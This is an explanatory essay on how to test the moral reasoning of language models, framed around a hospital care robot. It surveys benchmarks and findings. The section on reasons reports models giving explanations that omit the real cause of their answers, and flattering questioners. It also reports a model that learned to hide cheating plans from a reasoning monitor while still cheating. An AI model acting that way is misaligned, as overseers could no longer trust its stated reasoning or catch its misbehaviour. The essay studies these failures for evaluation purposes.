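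Haas and colleagues give an example involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Few people have probably written about such a case. A model that answers by resemblance might treat it as incest, a topic covered extensively in its training data, whether or not the usual objections to incest apply.

Another challenge is that many considerations can bear on one case, and their importance depends on the context. Haas and colleagues want testers to prepare a range of details to substitute into each question, some morally relevant and some not. The format of a question should make no difference, but Haas and colleagues describe research in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

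Morality varies between cultures and areas of life, and no clever question solves this problem of pluralism. In some families, a patient who hides his illness from his sons is exercising his right to privacy, and in others he is insulting them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements with people's on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed with people when most people agreed with each other, but when opinion was divided, they missed much of the variety and relied on a narrower set of values. A test with one right answer to every question could easily reward this narrowness. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a joint effort to write tests for particular cultures.

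The hospital can't wait for that, but it can avoid part of the problem by looking at how verdicts change with the facts. People who disagree about whether to tell the sons can still agree that their father's confusion would be a reason to tell them and that the colour of his pyjamas wouldn't be. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) similarly aims to measure competence by structural conditions rather than by comparison with people's answers. People will still disagree about the relevance of some facts, such as whether a son is the eldest, which matters a great deal in some families and not at all in others.

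### Testing with paired cases

The ideas of Haas and colleagues suggest a procedure the hospital could carry out itself. Suppose two elderly brothers share a room. One refuses his evening tablet, explains sensibly why, and asks the robot to tell nobody. The other, who is his next of kin, is asleep in the next bed and has asked the robot to wake him if anything happens. Should the robot wake him?

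1. Write a case that the system is unlikely to have read, as this one tries to be, and keep it private. Once a case is on the internet, the next model may learn the answer from it.
2. Before anyone runs the test, have experienced nurses agree on the verdict and on the facts it depends on. Suppose they agree that the robot should let the brother sleep because the patient is thinking clearly and the risk is small.
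3. Change one relevant fact without drawing attention to it. In the new version, the patient calls the robot by his late wife's name and can't say what the tablet is for. The word "confused" doesn't appear. The nurses now think the robot should wake the brother, who would know whether this is normal.
4. Go back to the original and change one irrelevant fact, preferably one that would mislead a system that goes by the wording. For instance, the patient might mention that he used to work on a dementia ward.
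5. Put the same question in different words and formats. Ask for a yes or no, then for a short answer, then for a choice from a list, and swap the order of the list. In some versions, have the questioner hint at the wrong answer.
6. Ask the system to explain its verdict, and check whether the explanation fits its other answers. If it says that it would let the brother sleep because the patient is lucid, its verdict should change when the lucidity goes.
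7. Repeat everything. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Then write new cases that depend on other facts.

Step 5 includes hints because of what *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* calls sycophancy, a tendency to favor answers that appeal to people over answers that are true. A system that agrees with every questioner might look consistent until two questioners disagree.

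*Discerning What Matters* suggests two more precautions. First, the tester shouldn't highlight the relevant facts, as most ready-made cases do. The tester could mention the late wife's name among details of the supper and the television programme. Second, the test should check whether the model recognises that it needs more information, which existing tests rarely do. The hospital could delete everything that shows whether the patient is thinking clearly and see whether the system asks for it.

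If the only relevant fact the testers vary is whether the patient is confused, a system could pass with the single rule "if the patient is confused, wake someone". Some cases should therefore reverse the usual effect of a fact. The patient's confusion is normally a reason to wake his brother, but it may be a reason not to if the brother has been trying to get him to sign something.

### A worked example with two systems

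In this invented example, a hospital gives systems A and B the same 100 cases, each with a yes-or-no verdict, and both get 90 right. By that measure they are equally good. Each system missed ten cases, so both got at least 80 of the same cases right. The hospital takes 80 of these and changes one fact in each. The change is relevant in 40 cases, where it reverses the correct verdict, and irrelevant in the other 40, where the verdict should stay the same.

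| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on the 100 original cases | 90 | 90 |
| Verdict changed after a relevant change (should be 40 of 40) | 36 | 14 |
| Verdict changed after an irrelevant change (should be 0 of 40) | 3 | 15 |
| Right verdicts on the 80 changed cases | 73 | 39 |

System A got 36 of the relevant changes and 37 of the irrelevant ones right, for a total of 73 out of 80, or 91%. It did as well on the changed cases as on the originals. System B got 14 and 25 right, for a total of 39 out of 80, or 49%. Tossing a coin would get 40 right on average.

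Another useful measure is how often a system changes its verdict after a relevant change minus how often it does so after an irrelevant one. System A scores 82.5 percentage points (90% minus 7.5%). System B scores −2.5 points (35% minus 37.5%), so it was about as likely to change its verdict when the patient's old job changed as when his state of mind did.

The hospital needs to test both relevant and irrelevant changes because a system can do well on one kind for a bad reason. A robot that always says "let him sleep" would never change its answer because of an irrelevant detail, and one that reversed its answer after every edit would respond to every relevant change. Subtracting how often the answer changes after irrelevant edits from how often it changes after relevant ones gives zero for both robots, and about zero for one that answers at random.

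Forty cases of each kind give only rough percentages. The 95% confidence interval for how often system A responds to relevant changes is about 77% to 96%, and for system B it is about 22% to 50%. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is very unlikely to be luck. But the calculation assumes the cases are a random sample of what the robot will meet, when they are actually cases that some nurses thought to write down.

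System B probably scored 90 out of 100 on the original cases because most were ordinary enough for the wording to reveal the verdict. A different morality from the nurses' would hardly explain why B changed 15 verdicts over details that no sensible moral view treats as relevant, although it would explain why B ignored some changes the nurses thought relevant. B might also have failed because it reads carelessly, which would be a fault in its comprehension and not specifically in its ethics. The hospital could check this by asking B what the patient had said.

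System A's result leaves more questions open. Its four failures might be scattered, or they might all be cases in which the patient is afraid of a relative, which would be a dangerous gap despite the 90% score. System A may also have learned from its training text how verdicts usually change when facts like these do. That would still be imitation in a sense, but to get new combinations of facts right, the system has to keep track of what the verdicts depend on. On a functional account, that is a large part of competence. Someone who thinks that understanding requires feeling will not be persuaded by 73 out of 80, or even by a perfect score.

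### Which account each part tests

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that recent tests use different definitions of moral competence, which leads to different conclusions about what models can do. The hospital should decide what it wants to measure before it adds up the scores.

If the hospital has adopted Hills's standard, the relevant changes matter because they test whether the system can draw the right conclusion from similar but different information. The request for an explanation tests another ability on her list. The hospital should also ask some questions in reverse. For example, it could tell the system that in a case much like this one the robot was right to wake the brother, and ask what might have made that right. A system that can only go from descriptions to verdicts won't be able to answer.

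Sliwa doesn't require explanations, so the hospital could leave them out when it tests a robot that hardly talks. Rewording and repetition matter more on her account, because they help show whether the system gets the right answer by knowledge or by luck. Finer distinctions also matter more. A patient who gives a strange reply may be confused, deaf, or still half asleep, and an agent that knows enough about why confusion matters should treat him differently in each case.

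Paired cases are least informative about Dishaw's standard. The hospital can ask the system which facts count for and against waking the brother, and give credit for a correct list even when the final verdict is wrong, as Dishaw does for the journalist who decides to lie to her parents. But the answers won't show whether the system uses those facts when it plans its round. To test that, the hospital has to give it a task, for example on a simulated ward where it can wake people and make phone calls and nobody mentions ethics.

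### People would fail some of these tests too

If the nurses took the same test, some of them would make mistakes. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* treats consistency as an uncontroversial requirement for a moral adviser, but accepts that human judgement tends to be inconsistent and that people can contradict themselves because of irrelevant differences in how an issue is described. Garcia and colleagues found a well-known example among their participants, who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several at a distance than with their own hands. Philosophers disagree about whether that difference is irrelevant, but few of the people who respond to it could say why it matters. We don't conclude that these people have no moral understanding, so it seems unfair to conclude it about a machine.

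This is partly right. Understanding comes in degrees, and a few failures don't show that a person or a machine has none. The hospital also can't tell whether 36 out of 40 is a good score without a comparison, so some of its nurses should take the test under the same conditions. If they average 33, it would be strange to reject system A for missing four.

The hospital should look at the kind of mistake as well as the number. When a vivid description sways a nurse, her colleagues have seen that mistake before and can allow for it, but nobody on the ward would expect a system to change its answer because two options on a list had swapped places.

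The test is also less necessary for people. A nurse's explanations are better evidence of understanding than those of a model trained on other people's explanations, and her colleagues have seen her at work for years. A robot's maker has to supply other evidence that it understands.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found stronger biases in language models than in people. But even a robot that made exactly the same mistakes as the nurses would be more dangerous in one respect. A nurse with a blind spot works one shift on one ward, and then someone else takes over. If the hospital buys fifty of these robots, all of them will have the same blind spot on the same night.

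## What tests of moral reasoning have found

Researchers have run tests of this kind on dozens of language models, so the hospital can read their results before it writes its own cases. Some researchers conclude that models find the moral considerations in a case at least as well as experts do, and others that models lack the basic consistency that moral judgement requires. Much of the disagreement arises because the tests measured different things and were run on different models.

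### Finding the facts that matter

*Discerning What Matters* splits moral reasoning into five tasks. After reading a short case, a person or a model lists the facts that matter, assigns them weights totalling 100, says why each one matters, makes an overall judgement, and says what else it would help to know. The researchers set these tasks to members of the public and to six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They kept the best public answer to each case, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

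On the first 12 cases, which came from published collections, no model did worse than the public on any task, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five. For a second experiment, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished database, removed the morally loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were worse than the public at identifying the relevant facts, and Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighting them. The other three models did no worse than the public on either task. All six were about as good as the public at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion.

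These differences are smaller than they sound. The published estimates imply that a person comparing a model's list of relevant facts with the public's would have preferred GPT-4o's list about 58% of the time in the first experiment and Claude's about 41% of the time in the second. The sample was also small, at twelve cases about personal relationships. Still, the second experiment is closer to the hospital's problem, because a robot on a ward would have to separate the relevant facts from the irrelevant ones itself.

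Professional philosophers also answered the second set of cases, and the raters liked their answers no better than the public's. Philosophers may have no advantage with everyday problems. It's also possible that the raters, who were members of the public, were no better at recognizing expert reasoning than the viewers in Hubert Dreyfus's story were at recognizing expert resuscitation. If so, their ratings can't show how close a model comes to expert reasoning.

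### Scoring models against philosophers' criteria

Testers can rely less on raters' impressions if experts write down beforehand what a good answer would contain. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI agent must decide how to act, for instance whether to bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

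Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something that would badly damage an answer, to +3, for something essential. A language model checks which criteria each answer meets. The criteria don't require a particular verdict. To test this, experts wrote strong answers on both sides of 30 dilemmas, and the two sides scored about the same.

Chiu and colleagues applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models wrote out before answering. On average, this reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those about identifying the relevant considerations, and 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. The gap is consistent with the great emphasis companies put on avoiding harm when they train models. Avoiding harmful advice is also easier, because a model can do it by saying very little. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often recommended a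 "nuanced compromise" without saying what anyone should do.

A larger model often scored lower than a smaller one from the same company, and success at mathematics or programming didn't predict the scores. Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. When they adjusted the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared. The unadjusted scores therefore partly measure how much a model writes.

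Zhu and Lazar later rescored 13 models' answers to the 500 public dilemmas, and the models scored between 63% and 75%. Zhu and Lazar point out that without human answers to the same task, even a score of 60% could be better or worse than human performance.

### Asking models to write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar also think the comparison was unfair. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer might mention, whereas the models had to write one coherent answer, and a good answer leaves some of those points out. So they had each model write its own criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had. A judge model then checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the model's criteria.

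| Model | Philosophers' criteria covered by the model's list | Score of the model's ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The four models in the lower rows have 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), small enough to run on a good home computer. Two of them covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can identify most of what matters in a dilemma.

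The result could equally mean that the measure is too easy. Many dilemmas call for some attention to honesty, consent, the people affected and the long-term consequences, so a long list of such considerations would match many of the philosophers' criteria whatever the case was about. Researchers could test this by scoring each list against the criteria for a different dilemma. If a list written about the friend's dinner covered 60% of the points about the scarce medicine, a score of 85% on the right dilemma would be much less impressive.

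The two groups in the table differ by about ten points or more on their ordinary answers, which suggests that identifying what to mention is easier than using it. But model size doesn't explain the gap. On the full set of 500 dilemmas, two newer small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 70% and 72%, about the same as GPT-5.4. Zhu and Lazar suspect that the later stages of training teach a model to organise what it has already learned.

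They also compared the philosophers' lists with those of 11 models on the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most ideas of their own. They counted 5,748 points unique to the models and 2,542 unique to the philosophers. However, about 45% of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion or presenting both sides fairly, which are good habits in an essay on any subject. On consequences, harms and benefits, the philosophers had slightly more unique points than the models, 917 to 878.

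Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rules by being too specific. They had one model rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms and another review the changes, and the average score rose from 71% to 89%. Gemma 3 4B's score also rose to 89%. This shows that the original scores depended a good deal on how the criteria were worded. But general criteria are easier to satisfy, and the rewriting narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from about 12 points to 8.

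The hospital can conclude that a current model will probably mention most of the considerations a philosopher would, but it learns less about whether the model can tell which consideration decides the case. A robot could list twenty considerations about whether to wake the patient's brother, including the brother's request to be woken, without recognizing that the patient's confusion matters most.

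### Stories that have nothing to do with the case

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short story before a moral question and measured how the probabilities of a model's answers changed. In one unpleasant story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. Other stories were neutral or pleasant. The researchers took their idea from psychologists who had reported that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls.

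Researchers tested a model's moral judgments before and after an unpleasant story. They used 687 cases with a clearly right action, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, and 500 everyday situations that the model had to call good, acceptable or wrong. The table gives the average probabilities before and after the story.

| Model | Right action in clear cases, no story | Right action, unpleasant story | "It's wrong" in everyday situations, no story | "It's wrong", unpleasant story |
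|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 66% | 44% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% | 95% | 51% | over 99% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98% | 95% | 56% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 99% | 55% | 87% |

The drop of 30 points in clear cases comes from one very small model, Llama. Most of that drop had little to do with the story's unpleasantness, since a neutral story also brought Llama down to 75%. GPT-4.1, the only large model, hardly changed in these cases. Its verdicts on everyday situations are more worrying, because the unpleasant content probably did make them harsher. A neutral story raised the probability of "wrong" only to 61%. For these questions, the researchers put the story in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, so the model may have treated it as a cue about how to behave.

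Shaw and colleagues found that telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably help. Letting Qwen3 4B reason before answering made little difference in the clear cases. In one example, the model wrote that someone who had just dealt with a dirty roommate might be in a bad mood, and used this to predict what the person would do. The question was what to do, but the model partly answered what people tend to do instead.

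### The same considerations, different verdicts

A few months after *Discerning What Matters*, some of the same researchers used its stories again and reached a much more hopeful conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases, and tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning set to high. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first on its own and then with something irrelevant added: one of Shaw's stories, some extra details, or an old conversation about something else.

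To compare the lists without a human or a model as judge, the researchers used a program that turns text into a vector of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The researchers matched each feature on one list with the most similar feature on the other and averaged these similarities.

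Irrelevant material usually changed how many features a model listed, but the features stayed similar, with average similarity ranging from 0.80 to 0.86 across the models. As a baseline, the lists a model wrote for two unrelated cases had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, and every model stayed well above its own baseline. A model with only half a billion parameters sometimes fell to about the level of unrelated cases, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

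An average similarity score could still miss the most important failure. Suppose a model lists ten features of the brothers' case. After an irrelevant story, nine of them reappear with a similarity of 0.87, but the patient's confusion is missing, and its closest match scores only 0.60. The average is then (9 × 0.87 + 0.60) / 10, or about 0.84, which looks excellent. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also score well by giving the same general list every time.

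Shaw's results can stand even if the lists are stable, because a model may identify the same considerations but weigh them differently. Shaw and colleagues found a hint of this in their data. When models judged 250 longer disputes from an internet forum and explained their verdicts, the stories shifted the probability of some verdicts by up to 28 points, but the moral values the models cited didn't vary significantly.

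Shaw's team also used mostly small models that answered at once, whereas Kilov's used large ones that reasoned first. The hospital can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from an easier question, because neither team gave the same models both tasks. It would have to collect both verdicts and lists from any robot it tested, preferably after something unpleasant had happened on the ward.

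Moral judgements should also depend on the relevant facts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tests 22 models by varying an action's consequences, the emotional force of the description and how close the people are to each other. Nearly all the models changed their judgements, but those that agreed with people about the original cases didn't necessarily change in the way people did. For example, a robot might agree with the nurses about a stranger's request for privacy but disagree with them when the relative at the door is a daughter.

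### A preference for doing nothing and for saying no

Some errors consistently push a model's answers in one direction. Cheung and colleagues gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually preferred to do nothing, more strongly than people did.

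A preference for inaction isn't obviously a mistake, since many people and some philosophers think that doing harm is worse than letting it happen. A bias toward answering "no" is harder to defend. In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite action. The people had no such tendency. A robot with this bias might say no when a nurse asks whether it should wake the patient's brother, and no again when she asks whether it should let him sleep.

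In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg found that models' judgements changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier claims about what models prefer in moral dilemmas don't hold up, because the studies partly measured the effect of how researchers presented the options.

These findings come from models that companies have long since replaced, and newer ones may have lost some of the biases.

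### Whether the verdicts form a ranking

If a nurse thinks that lying to a patient is worse than being late with his tablets, and that being late is worse than being curt with him, she should think that lying is worse than being curt. Judgements that fit together like this are transitive. Someone who weighs wrongs on a single scale will make transitive judgements, apart from occasional mistakes.

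Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026, all with reasoning switched off. Each model chose the worse of two violations, each of a different moral principle. There were seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being, which made 21 pairs. The researchers presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices per model and 60 sets in all.

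The researchers could read off the probability that a model would choose each option, so they didn't need to ask each question many times. A set of choices fits a ranking weakly if, whenever x stands above y in the ranking, the model calls x worse than y with a probability of at least 0.5. It fits firmly if that probability is always at least 0.9. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a ranking weakly and only 8 firmly. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting weakly and 6 firmly.

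A result of 36 out of 60 is far better than chance, although Wasson and colleagues view these results unfavorably. There are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, ways to answer 21 either-or questions, and only 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 of them fit a ranking of seven things. A model that answered at random would produce a ranking about once in 416 sets.

The order of the options is a more serious problem. When the researchers swapped which violation came first, the ranking, or the pattern of choices that broke it, changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed, with physical harm moving from the worst violation to second from the bottom. A model that favoured whichever option came first could produce that reversal if the researchers had listed the principles in a fixed order, and both of its rankings would still be transitive. Some of the 36 successes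 may therefore reflect the order of the options more than moral judgement.

Averaging the results hides all this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over the 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had ranked the same two worst and least bad. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. If the maker's brochure reports an average, the hospital should ask for the results from each set.

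People are also sensitive to order. The models had to answer without any reasoning, so they might do better if they could reason first. A robot that has to decide quickly may not have time to.

### Whether an agent's decisions hold steady

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, by Arno Libert and colleagues, comes closer to the hospital's situation because the models had to act in a simulated job. In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for a legal review. In another, an agent must decide whether to recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a bank's customer asks what the company does with personal data, and the agent can either answer or send a link to the privacy policy.

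Libert and colleagues worded each scenario in five ways and raised the stakes in five steps, for example from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a school. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 100 times on each of the 25 combinations of wording and stakes. In further versions, they added information that made one option better for everybody and gave the agent permission to choose it. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) also probes models' preferences by varying a parameter.

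The overall score combines four measures: whether the model's decision stayed the same after rewording, whether rising stakes pushed the decision consistently in one direction, whether the model was decisive, and whether it chose the better option in the versions that had one. Decisiveness, for example, is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the five levels of stakes, where p is how often the model takes the action at that level. A model that acts half the time at every level scores 0, and one that acts 90% of the time scores 0.64. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

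The models responded sensibly to the stakes. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, their decisions moved mostly in one direction or barely moved as the stakes changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost almost nothing and in 2% when it would take half the customer's pension. But wording could affect decisions just as much. For eight of the nine models, rewording at least one scenario changed how often the model acted by more than 50 percentage points at some level of stakes. The largest change was 99 points. A good score in one scenario also didn't predict a good score in another, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the bank.

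Libert and colleagues conclude from this that the idea of alignment with human values may not yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models. Three scenarios are too few to support such a broad claim. The scenarios were also chosen to be close calls with two defensible options, and a small push has the most effect when a choice is finely balanced. A conscientious person might choose differently in such cases on different days without being incoherent.

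The versions with a clearly better option are stronger evidence against the models. In the bank scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 insisted on giving details from internal documents after the legal team had warned that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked for the link. Its score implies that it chose the better option in only about 72% of such runs. GPT-5.4 chose the better option in all of them, although it was inconsistent when no option was clearly better.

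Even the close calls matter in practice to a hospital. Two nurses might record the same refusal in different words, and that shouldn't change how their patients' families are treated.

### Situations that nobody has described

The tests discussed so far, even the noisiest, all began with a written description. EgoNormia (Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real situations by using video filmed from a participant's viewpoint to test whether a model understands the physical and social norms of a scene. Zhu and Lazar report that the best models that could process both images and text still performed far below humans. They accept that a model could be good at listing considerations and still fail to see what matters in a messier setting.

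Part of the difficulty may be visual. A model that can't tell whether someone is offering a hand or pushing will give the wrong answer, however good its ethics are. Asking it to describe the scene first would help separate mistakes in vision from mistakes in moral reasoning.

### How far the results support Hills's six abilities

Under Hills's standard, a person must be able to explain a moral claim in her own words, and models do best on this requirement. People rated models' explanations as highly as the public's or higher, and models' ordinary answers covered most of what philosophers had asked for. The judge model in MoReBench agreed fairly well with experts about whether an answer made a particular point, which is some evidence that models can also follow other people's explanations.

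Large models seem to go easily from a reason to a conclusion when the case is clear, as GPT-4.1 did before and after the unpleasant stories. It is harder to say that they can draw the right conclusion when the information is similar but not the same. Their verdicts change with stakes and relationships, but they have also changed with word order, labels and rephrasing. A robot has this ability only in part if its verdicts change with sentence structure as well as with relevant facts such as a price.

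None of these tests requires a model to work out the reason for a given verdict, so the last two abilities on Hills's list remain untested. Testing them might reveal more than another request for advice, because a model that has learned to produce a balanced discussion of any dilemma would have to say which facts settle the one in question.

The newest models in these experiments, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from the first half of 2026, and the best-known evidence of bias concerns models at least two years older. Companies have since released stronger models, so the hospital can't assume that its robot has the faults described here or that it is free of them. The hospital should repeat the easiest checks, such as swapping the options and rewording the question, on the exact version it would be buying, and again whenever the maker updates the software.

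## Whether the agent's reasons guide its judgements and actions

Suppose the care robot passes the written test about the two brothers. It doesn't wake the sleeping brother, and when a nurse asks why, it replies that the patient was thinking clearly and that the risk was small. Both statements are true, and together they justify what it did. But the robot may have learned in training that people complain when a machine wakes them. In that case it would have let the patient sleep whatever state he was in.

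Another robot might judge, for the right reasons, that it should wake a confused patient's brother, but then continue its round without waking him. So the hospital has to check whether the reasons a robot gives are the ones that produce its judgements, and whether it acts on those judgements.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can omit the cause of its answer. They gave two models some multiple-choice questions with worked answers, in which the right option was always (A), and then a new question. The models chose (A) more often than they otherwise would have, even when it was wrong, and defended it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions for newer models that reason at length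 before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about 25% of the time, compared with about 39% for DeepSeek R1.

Training can widen this gap. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to do so. The model learned to leave such plans out of its written reasoning, but it still often cheated. Similarly, if a hospital had its robot retrained whenever a bad reason appeared in its log, the robot might record fewer bad reasons but behave much as it did before.

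Models have also adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person prompting them, according to work by Simmons (2022) on "moral mimicry" cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026). A care robot might talk about a father's dignity to a religious son and about confidentiality to the hospital's lawyer. This can be honest, since both reasons may have counted, and a good doctor also chooses reasons that a particular family will understand. But it is a problem if the robot would have defended the opposite decision just as fluently to someone who seemed to want it. Lazar thinks current models can easily produce an ad hoc justification for any side of a question. The experiment with unpleasant stories is consistent with this view, because the stories shifted models' verdicts on forum disputes without significantly changing the values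 the models cited.

Written reasoning can still affect a model's answer, because the model generates each word based on all the text before it, including its own reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, then letting the model finish. The reasoning strongly affected the answers on some tasks and had little effect on others. The hospital could run a similar test by changing "he knows what the tablet is for" to "he doesn't know what the tablet is for" in the robot's reasoning. If the robot still lets the brother sleep, and hasn't gone back to the case and noticed the mistake, the patient's state of mind probably had little effect on its answer.

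### People make up reasons too

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate moral statements in a survey. A trick in the survey form then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that participants seemed to have taken the opposite view. When the researchers asked them to explain their ratings, 69% of the participants missed at least one of the two changes. Many of them argued coherently for a position they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

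A false explanation therefore doesn't show that someone lacks moral understanding. Dishaw requires a person to be disposed to use a fact correctly in deciding what to do, but doesn't require her to report her decisions accurately afterwards. A nurse might let the brother sleep because the patient is lucid, and then tell her manager that she was following hospital policy. She would have understood her situation but misdescribed her thinking. The robot has the opposite and worse problem, since it recites the patient's lucidity but never uses it in deciding what to do.

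Colleagues can also hold each other to the reasons they state, which may not work with a machine. If a nurse has told everyone that lucidity is what matters, someone will remind her when she ignores it next week, so her explanation can shape her later decisions even if it didn't cause the first one. A robot that forgets each conversation isn't under that pressure. Lazar makes a related point about coherence, meaning that an agent's judgements make sense together across cases. If a model has to be coherent, he argues, people can be more confident that its justifications track its motivations and predict what it will do.

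### Looking for moral concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look at what goes on in a network while it judges, much as they have done with emotion concepts. Yu and colleagues looked for five moral concerns that some psychologists regard as basic: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven pretrained models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each. Their method had five main steps:

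1. They assembled about 200 short scenarios for each concern, and a similar number about breaches of mere convention.
2. They fed each scenario to a model and recorded the network's activity, a long list of numbers, at the last token. They did this at every layer, since a network processes text in a series of stages.
3. For each concern, they averaged the activity over its scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios. They scaled the result to a length of one, which gave a direction for that concern.
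4. They fed the model posts from the forum Reddit that people had labelled by moral concern, and measured how far the activity for each post lay along the direction.
5. They added some of the direction to the model's activity, or took some away, while the model answered questions, and recorded how its answers changed. Researchers call this steering.

Suppose the model's activity consisted of only two numbers. If they averaged (5, 6) for scenarios about care and (2, 2) for the others, the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, would give the direction for care, (0.6, 0.8). A post with activity (4, 3) would score 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. To steer the model towards care with a strength of 5, a researcher would add 5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3, 4), to its activity.

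All seven pretrained models had a usable direction for each of the five concerns, so they had picked up something of these concepts just by learning to predict text. Instruction tuning changed these existing directions. For example, it separated care more sharply in the smaller Llama model and blurred all five concerns in the smallest Qwen model. The separation was often modest, and in the weakest cases a post about the relevant concern outscored a comparison post only a little over 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

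Steering had clearer effects. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the model's support for the concern rose and fell roughly in proportion to how much of the direction the researchers added or removed. Yu and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second kind of network, to break the activity into narrower features. In one Llama model, they found separate features within care for physical suffering and emotional distress. Steering with the ten features closest to a direction worked at least as well as steering with the whole direction in 17 of the 20 combinations they tried.

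Yu and colleagues conclude that models don't merely mimic moral language. Their results make it hard to argue that nothing inside a model corresponds to a concern such as care. But the team measured the effects of steering with questionnaires, mainly one on which people rate how well general moral statements describe their views. Changing a model's answers to these is more like changing what a nurse says about compassion than how she treats a patient. Adding a pattern can also change an answer that the model would normally reach without using that pattern.

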